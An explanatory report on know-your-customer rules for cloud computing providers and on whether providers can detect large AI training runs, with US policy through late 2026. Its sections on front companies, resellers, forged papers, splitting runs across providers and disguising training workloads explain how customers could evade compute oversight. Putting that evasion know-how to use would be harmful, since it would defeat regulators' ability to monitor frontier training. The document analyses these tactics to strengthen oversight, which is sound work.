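# Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing providers as a way to verify limits on AI training

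## What would cloud providers have to know about their AI customers?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing would require companies that rent out the hardware for training large artificial intelligence models to identify their biggest customers, find out who owns or controls them, and decide whether their activity calls for closer checks or a report to a government. Banks have followed similar rules for decades. In AI policy, the idea dates from 2023. It appeals to people who want to limit, or at least monitor, the training of the most powerful models, because cloud providers have their own billing and usage records. Without those records, a government that sets such a limit depends largely on what AI companies report about themselves.

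### Chips, operations and thresholds

An AI model learns from data during a training run, and people then use the finished model, which is called inference. A training run takes so many operations, usually multiplications and additions, that no single chip could finish it in a useful time. Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of AI accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, and join them with very fast network links. With the methods of the early 2020s, the chips had to be close together, so training took place in large data centres. Microsoft built one near Des Moines, Iowa, solely for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Microsoft's paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (May 2023) describes a single system there with more than 10,000 graphics processing units, a common type of accelerator, and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second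 for each server that holds them.

Such a building costs so much that developers often rent computing power instead. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer uses raw hardware over a network and chooses what software to run, while the owner keeps the premises, the machines and the ability to switch them off. Policy researchers call computing power "compute", and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses "compute provider" for any company that makes it available for AI. The term includes companies such as Meta that mainly supply their own AI teams, so that a developer cannot escape the rules by labelling its use internal.

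A reporting threshold is the number of operations, or the amount of hardware, above which a duty to report or obtain a licence applies. The best-known figure is 10²⁶ operations, from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which has since been revoked. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of that size would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which were cutting-edge in early 2024, 90 days if the chips achieved 34% of their peak speed.

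### The banking model and the origin of the proposal

US law requires a bank to identify its customers, assess the risk they pose and, when a customer is a company, identify the people who ultimately own or control it (its beneficial owners). The bank must look more closely at risky customers, monitor accounts over time and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Examiners then check the bank's compliance. The FFIEC, the interagency council of US bank regulators, publishes procedures for them in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. These include checking, among other things, whether the bank has guidance for staff on what to do when a customer's information is insufficient or inaccurate.

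Microsoft applied this principle to AI in May 2023. It wanted governments to license both the most capable models and the data centres behind them. In one sentence of a long paper, it also suggested, as "one possible approach", that data-centre operators report to a regulator heavy use consistent with a large training run. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took the idea to a Senate subcommittee in September. Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, asked for "KY3C" rules, under which companies would know their customers, their cloud and their content. But the customer check was mainly about who gets to use a finished model and whether they might commit theft or fraud with it.

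A month later, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a version that bears on training. The check would depend on how much computing power a customer used, with a threshold at about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips but could rent them, and US providers had no duty to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim wanted to close this gap in US export controls and to let the government see who was working at the frontier of AI.

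Egan and Heim also drew warnings from banking. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties and few banks complied, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers broke larger sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that is now a crime in itself. A developer could do something similar with a training run. Complying with financial-crime rules also cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

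### Four roles, and reporting

In March 2024 Heim and Egan, now with six co-authors, expanded the proposal into a general account of what providers could do for regulators, and described four roles. As a securer, the provider guards its buildings, machines and networks so that thieves cannot copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. As a record keeper, it stores high-level data on which customer used what, so that investigators can later trace a harmful system back to its developer. As a verifier, it actively checks customers' claims. If a customer claims to be training several small models, the provider checks that the pattern of use fits the claim and does not look like one large model above the threshold. As an enforcer, it withholds computing power, for example until a developer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run.

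None of these roles by itself gives a government any information. Heim and colleagues treat reporting separately, and in many cases they would have the provider keep its records private unless it finds a violation or receives a warrant. They reserve advance reports for special cases, and give a large training run as an example. This matters for verifying limits on training, because a provider could fill all of these roles in good faith and the regulator might still not know how many large runs had taken place.

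### A check on one customer

Suppose a young company unknown to the provider asks for 30,000 H100 chips for six months, enough for about 10²⁶ operations on the estimate above. What happens next if the provider follows the requirements Egan and Heim sketch?

The provider knows about the order before any chips start running. Chips are scarce, and the customer usually has to negotiate with a sales team even at the lower threshold Egan and Heim had in mind, where a purchase costs tens of millions of dollars. This order is even larger. The provider can work out whether the customer could cross the threshold from the type of chip, the number and the rental period. A customer that starts small and keeps buying is harder to spot in advance. For that case, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off access if the customer reaches it without having passed the check.

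The company then gives the provider its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, articles of association, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For each beneficial owner, the provider also collects a full name with any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document. Egan and Heim use FinCEN's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. The provider's staff compare the company's information with government registries at home and abroad.

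A customer calls for a closer look if the company or an owner appears on a sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of parties that face special export restrictions. The same is true if board members have significant ties to a country of concern, or if nobody can say where the money comes from. Banks respond to such signs with enhanced due diligence, which Heim and colleagues point out can include commissioning intelligence reports on a customer and its owners.

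The company also declares what it plans to use the chips for, and if it intends to sublet them, the provider looks into the sub-tenants. During the rental, the provider compares the declaration with high-level patterns of use, without reading the customer's code or data. A customer that declared inference but appears to be training has to explain the discrepancy.

Finally, the provider grants access, or refuses it if a rule forbids the sale, and keeps a record either way. A later and stricter proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would have providers deny computing power above the threshold to every unverified user and let regulators inspect their customer records and usage logs.

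Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider reports customers that match a "high-risk" profile written by the government, so an American developer with nothing suspicious on file could cross the threshold without being reported. But one of the risk factors they suggest is a request for far more computing power than the current leading models needed, so a run that large would be reported whoever ordered it. To verify a fixed limit, a government would have to require reports based on size alone, which is closer to what Microsoft had suggested.

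### Why check at the provider?

The burden looks light because so few companies can afford a training run above the threshold. Egan and Heim counted only a handful of models at that level in 2023, and far fewer providers can host such runs than there are banks in the world. That depends on keeping the threshold at a suitable level. They expected training requirements to keep doubling every six to twelve months, which would bring more customers under the rules each year, while better algorithms would let developers build the same capabilities with fewer operations. They therefore want government and industry to review the threshold regularly.

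Renting also leaves the owner in control, because a provider can restrict or end a rental at any stage, whereas an exporting country cannot recall a chip that has gone abroad or decide what its new owner does with it. Egan and Heim preferred monitored access to a blanket ban on Chinese customers partly for this reason. But this advantage lasts only until training ends. Microsoft conceded that moving model weights across borders is trivial, so a provider that learns after training that its customer was a front can close the account but cannot recover the model.

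Much of the information already exists, too, though providers can be more confident about how much a customer used than about who the customer is. Providers log the hardware that each customer requests and the hours of use because they bill for them, and Heim and colleagues judge these records highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Customers can fake much of their identifying information, which includes names, billing addresses and IP addresses. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded twenty monitoring and control mechanisms by readiness and reached a similar ordering, with billing records "currently deployable" and customer checks "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

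There is also a legal objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, for the view that customer checks in the cloud are incompatible with other rules, notably on privacy. Heim and colleagues reply that their targets are a few large companies, and that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mostly protect individuals. This argument is stronger for usage data than for identity checks, because files on beneficial owners include home addresses and dates of birth.

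Heim and colleagues call this a conceptual model, not a policy blueprint ready for implementation. They do not explore much of the legal side of applying it across countries, and they leave open whether providers should accept these roles at all. Later writers have mostly kept the idea but expect less from it. *Beyond Training* (2026), which is about the use of finished models, sums up the literature on such intermediaries as finding them "necessary but insufficient".

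### Front companies, resellers and forged papers

A buyer that would fail the check can set up a shell company with no record against it and order through that company. Banks often face this problem, and FinCEN has struggled with it for years. In 2023 Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement for companies to disclose their owners, due to start in January 2024, would reduce the risk, but they expected determined actors to keep hiding. The definition of an owner makes this easier, because if five partners each hold 20% of a company, none of them reaches the 25% threshold. The provider then has to find out who exercises "substantial control", which is much harder to establish from documents.

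Resellers cause a different problem, because no one has to lie to the provider. If a genuine company rents a large cluster and sublets it, the provider has accurate records about that company but not about whoever is using the cluster. Looking into sub-tenants helps only if the reseller keeps equally good records on its own customers, so every reseller in the chain would have to be under the same duty as the provider.

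Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that websites already claimed to use neural networks to produce convincing photographs of fake identity documents, and that the same methods might produce fake business documents. Checking company registries is a partial defence, since it would expose a forged certificate of incorporation for an unregistered company but not a properly registered shell company.

Egan and Heim give the same reply to all three problems. They argue that there are so few customers of this size that someone can investigate each one in depth, and they suggest that a government team make its own inquiries and spot checks. Their argument is convincing for a customer that arrives with one huge order. A company with no known researchers, products or investors would look odd if it were about to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and an investigator should be able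 to find out why within a few weeks.

The reply is much weaker for a customer that never looks large. Ansari observes that a developer turned away by one provider can spread its demand over several providers or countries. Each provider then sees only a medium-sized account, and the deep investigation never starts unless someone connects the accounts. Egan and Heim want providers to share information so that these connections can be made. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so they ask for official guidance and possibly legislation. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

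Cloud providers have no trouble identifying the best-known AI developers. Google trains models in its own data centres, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon, which supplied their computing power. Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives for developers and providers in such relationships to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. Identity checks would not help with this problem. Heim and colleagues instead propose protections and rewards like those in whistleblower schemes, rules to keep providers and customers independent, and, if necessary, direct inspection by the regulator.

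## How could a provider tell that a customer is training a large model?

A provider that knows who its customer is still has to find out how much computing power the customer uses, and what for. Heim and colleagues call the first task compute accounting and the second workload classification. Compute accounting is easier because the provider can do most of it from its own billing records.

### Counting operations

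The basic formula is:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of use

"Utilisation" is the share of their peak speed that chips reach. It stays well below 100% in a large training run because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

The estimate by Heim and colleagues for 10²⁶ operations, 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation, does not quite fit this formula. The usual figure for the H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds. That gives:

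60,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

On these figures, about 38,000 chips would be enough. Heim and colleagues give no peak speed with their example, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Training would need 60,000 chips if the peak speed were about 630 trillion operations a second, or if utilisation were about 22%. The difference matters because, on the lower figure, the young company that asked for 30,000 chips for six months would cross the threshold after about 115 days, with two months of its rental left.

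A chip's peak speed also depends on the length of the numbers it processes. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov estimated that using 8-bit numbers makes older chips about 2 times as fast and Nvidia's newer Rubin chips about 4.4 times as fast. A provider cannot tell from a bill which number format a customer uses, so a rule that counts operations has to state how it treats shorter numbers.

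The simplest way for a provider to estimate a customer's total compute is to use billing records and an assumed utilisation. If the provider assumes 34%, it flags customers that use at least 38,000 H100s for 90 days. If it assumes 100%, which no real run achieves, it flags customers with as few as 13,000, and it can be sure it hasn't missed a 16-bit run above the threshold. The total is useful even if the provider doesn't know what the customer is doing, because no single training run can use more compute than the customer's total.

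A provider can get closer to the true figure by measuring. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute, and the provider can also track data moving in and out of a chip's memory, traffic between machines, and power use. Power use is a rough guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done, and Heim and colleagues suggest calibrating it for each type of device. Some customers rent "bare metal", where they run all the software on the machine themselves. The provider then probably cannot read the chip counters without the customer's help, but it still controls the network. Even a precise count is an upper bound for any one training run, because some of the operations may belong to other work.

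### Telling training from inference

A customer with 40,000 chips could be training one huge model or serving a finished one to millions of users, but the two workloads differ physically. Serving a model, called inference, passes data forward through it once. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's parameters should change, and then an update that changes them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

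For a frontier training run in 2024, Heim and colleagues expected tens of thousands of chips, a fairly constant level of use, regular patterns of communication between machines, and little traffic with the internet. Inference at scale involves constant traffic with users. Providers already hold much of the data they would need to spot these differences:

| Data | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
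|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
| How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |

Providers normally cannot inspect customers' code, training data or settings, because they design their services to prevent it. The table is based on privacy policies, other public information and six interviews that Heim and colleagues held with large and small commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The interviewees said that providers often already collect usage data to understand what customers are running and improve the service. Six interviews is a small sample, and a provider that looks at usage patterns to tune its network may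 not have kept the data in a form that an investigator could use.

Heim and colleagues also sketch a procedure in which the provider first lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. There may be only a few. The provider runs or simulates different kinds of work on each, and uses the recordings to set simple thresholds or to train a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. During a rental, it compares the customer's declaration with the classifier's output, and investigates further if the two don't match or the classifier's result is uncertain.

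### How well do classifiers work?

The evidence available in 2024 came mostly from research computing. Heim and colleagues cite the MIT Supercloud Dataset (Tang et al., 2022), which has machine-level data on more than 3,000 workloads that ran on AI accelerators. Weiss et al. (2022) used this data to distinguish AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. A commercial cloud provider would have a different task, picking out one very large training run among its customers' workloads. Heim and colleagues add that researchers in this field mostly ran the workloads themselves, on few types and sizes of hardware, and probably with more uniform software and datasets than real customers use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, still listed how to reliably distinguish training, inference and non-AI work as an open question. *Hardware-Enabled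 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) said that robust indicators "must be identified".

Two tests from 2026 address this question directly. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop's graphics card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. They took nine standard readings from the chips every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It was at least 99.4% accurate on each type of chip that was new to it, which would be useful to a provider that has just installed new hardware.

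Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified workloads without using the chip's own readings. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI tasks. A classifier using these traces could tell training, inference and other work apart 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. A provider could install such a probe in its own building without asking the customer for anything.

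Both tests were very small compared with a frontier run. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight chips, and a run of 10²⁶ operations needs nearly five thousand times as many. Larger runs may well be easier to detect, since they found training on several chips harder to hide than training on one. They also cite a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud (Patel et al., 2023) that found different power patterns for training and inference across a large fleet. But small tests cannot reproduce the variety of real customers, and only providers have the data to study that variety.

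### False alarms

How useful an accuracy of 95% or 98% is in practice depends on how rare large training runs are. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers who use AI chips, ten of them are training a model above the threshold, and the classifier misclassifies 5% of customers in each group. It will catch nine or ten of the large runs, but it will also flag about 50 of the other 990 customers, so about five out of six alarms will be false.

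Rahman and Tajdari's better classifier does not remove the problem. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the cases that were not training, so with the same invented customers it would raise about 30 false alarms and ten correct ones. In their test, 97.4% of alarms were correct, but 867 of the 1,404 runs were training runs, a far higher share than a provider would expect to find.

A provider can reduce false alarms by first counting each customer's chips and hours, then running the classifier only on customers with enough of both to cross the threshold. If only 40 of the 1,000 customers qualify, and the ten large runs are among them, a classifier with a 5% error rate will produce one or two false alarms, which staff can look into by hand. This works as long as the threshold is so high that few customers come near it.

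Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to set the level low and accept more false alarms, while a provider would set it high to avoid bothering legitimate customers. If the law leaves the setting to providers, they will probably miss more training runs than a regulator would like.

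### Reinforcement learning and several sites

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, so a customer can spend much of a training run on work that looks like serving a finished model. Heim and colleagues were thinking mainly of pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Ansari warns that classification depends on training and inference having distinct signatures, which may become harder to separate as the two converge.

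This stage now accounts for important gains in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model had nearly identical results in pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among the kinds of training they recorded, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it.

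When a customer trains a model across several sites, the sites have to exchange data during the run, so they no longer show one of the signs that Heim and colleagues looked for, little traffic with the outside. But providers meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters, and its amount and timing can indicate that machines elsewhere are taking part. If one provider owns all the sites, Heim and colleagues consider detection relatively straightforward because the provider can combine its records. If the sites belong to several providers, each has records for only part of the run.

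### Disguise and structuring

Some customers will try to make training look like something else. Heim and colleagues reply that disguise wastes computing power, and that the waste may be too expensive on a run costing tens of millions of dollars. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training and found that they cut its speed by between 28% and 69%. A run that would have taken 90 days would take between 125 and 293 days on the same chips. The extra chip-hours would make the customer look larger in the billing records, even if the classifier failed to detect the training.

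That is a real deterrent for a company racing its competitors, but less of one for a government or a well-funded group that wants a particular model and can wait. For them, the chance of getting caught matters more. After Gargiulo and Kulp trained their detector on other disguises, it caught at least 99% of the training runs under three of the four methods and 48–88% under the hardest. Adding a rule to detect a telltale dip in power raised the last figure to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari alternately improved the disguise and the classifier over five rounds. Detection of unfamiliar disguises fell as low as 43% when the evader knew how the classifier worked, but stayed above 99% for the disguises they tried on several chips at once.

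In both studies the same people designed the disguise and the detector, and Gargiulo and Kulp say their attacks are not a comprehensive test. A detector can also go out of date quickly. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught only 30–74% of the hardest kind of disguised run when it had not been trained on any disguised runs. Providers would therefore have to keep testing and retraining their classifiers for as long as the rule was in force.

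A customer can split a training run among providers, which is called structuring, without disguising the work. Heim and colleagues want providers to track how fast a customer computes as well as the total amount of computation, because a customer who uses one provider after another may stay below the threshold at each but still compute at the rate of a frontier run. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist (2025) that split runs are detectable, but the argument relies on each provider being able to classify the work on its own chips.

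Heim and colleagues' main response to structuring, in which a developer splits training among providers to stay below the threshold, is that it would require too many providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold is slightly above what current models need, the next generation will need around ten times the threshold, and a developer would have to use more than ten providers to keep each share below it. Few companies can supply that much computing power, and making their data centres work together would be slow and difficult.

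### When frontier models fit under the threshold

This reply holds only if frontier models stay far above the threshold, and by late 2026 many did not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Radar Digital reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance marks. According to backslashN, a later clarification on Twitter confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A developer with Anthropic's methods could therefore train such a model at a single provider, and a provider that reported only runs above 10²⁶ operations would not report it.

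The largest models may still be above the threshold. Nesov points out that the statement covers "most" of the models, so the strongest, such as Claude Fable, could be exceptions. Nesov's rough guess for Fable is 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Splitting a run of that size would take four providers, which is far easier to arrange than more than ten. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run will use 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Splitting that run would take more than fifteen providers, so the original argument would hold again.

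Even then, it would not hold for long. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ about fifteen months from now. A developer that needs more than ten providers today could then do the same job at one.

Providers can count operations against a fixed threshold as well as before, but the count becomes less closely linked to the danger that the rule is supposed to limit. Regulators could lower the threshold to restore that link, but a run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 3,800 H100s for 90 days. Many more customers can afford a run of that size and many more providers can host it, so false alarms would rise and structuring (splitting a run to stay under the threshold) would become easier.

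AI companies have started to discuss limits that do not depend on the number of operations used in training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that this measure has drawbacks, and Radar Digital reports that Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including tests of what finished models can do and how well they can escape monitoring. A cloud provider cannot work out any of these from its bills, power meters or network traffic. The evidence would have to come from the developers, or from outside evaluators with access to their models.

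## What has the United States required of cloud providers?

No US law in force makes a cloud provider report a training run because of its size. In 2024 the federal government proposed a similar rule, for foreign customers only, but did not finalise it. Since 19 November 2026, an export control has required a licence when data centres abroad supply more than a modest amount of computing power to companies with a parent in China or certain other countries.

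### From hackers to training runs

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before anyone could trace them. The order directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and it did not concern AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks, and called for foreign resellers to make the same identity checks. Neither order bound providers directly, because Commerce first had to turn their instructions into a rule.

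Another part of the 2023 order, which took effect sooner, used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed making these reports quarterly. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

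On 29 January 2024, Commerce published its proposal, which would have required each US cloud provider to run a written customer identification programme. Providers would have to ask customers where they were based and collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses from which they used the account. If the customer was a company, they would also have to identify its beneficial owners. Providers would certify to Commerce every year that their programmes met the standard, but would normally keep the customer files themselves.

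A provider could have sold through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own customer identification programme. If the provider learned that a reseller was neglecting its checks and not correcting the problem, it would have had to end the relationship. This would have extended the duty to foreign resellers, but American providers would have had to police companies in other countries.

Separately, a provider would have had 15 days to tell Commerce about a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the model's weights. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model to later notices, so the proposal contained no fixed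 reporting threshold and did not adopt the 2023 order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Commerce could also impose "special measures" forbidding or restricting accounts for a particular foreign person, or for customers from a whole country, if it found that they were using American infrastructure for cyberattacks. Violations would fall under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows civil fines of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

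This proposal never became binding. A draft House bill from January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, would have given Commerce 180 days to write rules on verifying foreign customers, which would make little sense if such rules already existed. The export rule of November 2026 did not finalize the proposal either. It amends ten parts of the federal trade regulations, but not the part Commerce had chosen for the 2024 proposal. It is less clear whether Commerce has formally withdrawn the proposal, but withdrawal would not change what providers are required to do.

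### Cost, hackers and American customers

The proposed identity checks would have been expensive because they applied to accounts of any size. Someone who rents a small server for a website usually signs up online in a few minutes with a payment card. Providers would have had to determine whether each customer was foreign and keep a file on every one who was. Customers who disliked this could have moved to a European or Asian competitor that did not check, and some of the lost business would probably have been legitimate.

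It was also doubtful that the identity checks would improve security much. A hacker needs a server only briefly and can get one by using a stolen identity and card or by breaking into an honest customer's account. Commerce partly conceded this by offering to exempt providers from the checks if they ran a good programme for detecting and deterring abuse.

Both objections are much weaker against a duty limited to large training runs, like the one Egan and Heim proposed. The 2024 proposal combined identity checks on large numbers of customers, aimed at hackers, with occasional reports aimed at AI developers. Most of its cost came from the identity checks.

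The omission of American customers is a more serious defect if the aim is to verify a limit on training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, so no provider would have reported their training runs under this rule. The government responded in 2024 that these companies already had to report their own runs. That requirement ended when Trump revoked the order, and even while it was in force, it gave the government no second source for checking the developers' figures.

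California came closer to filling this gap in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, American or foreign, that used enough computing power to train a covered model, meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Operators would have had to ask about the customer's business purpose, assess whether it intended to train such a model, keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. They would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 53, the narrower law California passed a year later, places duties on developers and does not require providers to check their customers.

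### Encrypted data and customer records

In 2025 Lu raised a Fourth Amendment objection in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* to rules that compel access to customers' encrypted data. The amendment protects people and companies from unreasonable searches, and a customer who encrypts its training data and code has plainly tried to keep them private. The system that Heim and colleagues describe largely avoids this problem because it does not read the customer's code or data.

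Banking law gives some support to the distinction. The Supreme Court upheld the record-keeping duties of the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974, and held two years later that bank customers have no Fourth Amendment protection for records that belong to the bank. A cloud bill looks much like such a record. The argument is weaker for detailed measurements of what a customer's chips are doing, since the Court decided in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for a person's mobile-phone location history, even though the phone company holds it. The 2024 proposal also covered some facts, such as how a customer protects its model weights, that a provider could not learn from its own measurements and would have had to ask the customer for.

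The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars providers from disclosing customer content or records, even ordinary usage records, to the government. Providers may share records other than content with private parties, but they may share them with the government only under exceptions such as the customer's consent, an emergency or a legal demand. Josh Gottheimer's office notes in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) that this creates a legal risk for a provider that wants to report something suspicious. A standing duty to report large training runs would therefore be safest if Congress enacted it, or if contracts required customers to consent to such reports.

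### The turn to export control

For years, export law did not restrict rented computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS confirmed this view in 2014. Egan and Heim had wanted to close this rental gap.

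The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with rules that varied by group of countries, and added new controls on some model weights. In May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It instead issued narrower guidance, which did not cover ordinary commercial training. The guidance warned that exporters could need a licence if they knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese companies and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

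US policy on chip sales then loosened for a time. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced BIS's presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review. But by August, BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links that effort to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had drawn attention to the practice.

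### The rule of November 2026

The result was *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which took effect at once and allowed public comment afterwards. It applies to customers that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo ("Group D:5"), such as China. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

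The BIS rule ties the licence requirement to movements of the chip and changes in its use, without declaring that renting out a chip is an export. For example, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre in Malaysia if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. If the chips are already there and the operator later takes on such a customer, the change of use counts as a new transfer, and the operator or another party to the transfer needs a licence. Because the requirement is tied to the chip, it also applies to data centres with no American owner, which the 2024 proposal would mostly not have covered.

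Data centres and chip exporters have to check whether their customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons in the listed countries. They can't avoid this duty by asking no questions, since "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. The rule is therefore a KYC rule in practice, but it concerns where a customer's parent is based. It gives providers no reason to collect information on what a British or Brazilian customer is training.

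Data centres that were serving covered customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule's wording, they must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could limit their supply of new chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable", so operators may dispute whether their past services broke the law.

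BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The exemption spares large Chinese internet companies' ordinary business, but a provider has to know what its customer is running to apply it. Recommenders are AI models that also involve training and inference, so a classifier that separates training from inference can't identify them. A customer could also switch the same chips from recommendations to a language model a month later. The provider will probably have to rely on the customer's declaration and contract, perhaps with some checks of its usage.

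The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), US-headquartered companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. These reports may give the government a better record of where chips are, but hardly any record of what anyone trains on them.

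### What 12 million TPP buys

The licence duty begins above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 H100s. Running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, they would perform:

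760 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is one fiftieth of 10²⁶, which the same chips would need more than 12 years to reach. The threshold is low even for the Chinese companies that the rule is meant to restrain. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which is about 2.7 times the threshold. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower links between chips.

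TPP also deals with part of the number-format problem. An H100's TPP stays the same when it switches to 8-bit numbers, because the shorter numbers offset the gain in speed. Switching formats therefore doesn't change how much of the threshold a customer uses, though the customer still gets more operations from the same hardware.

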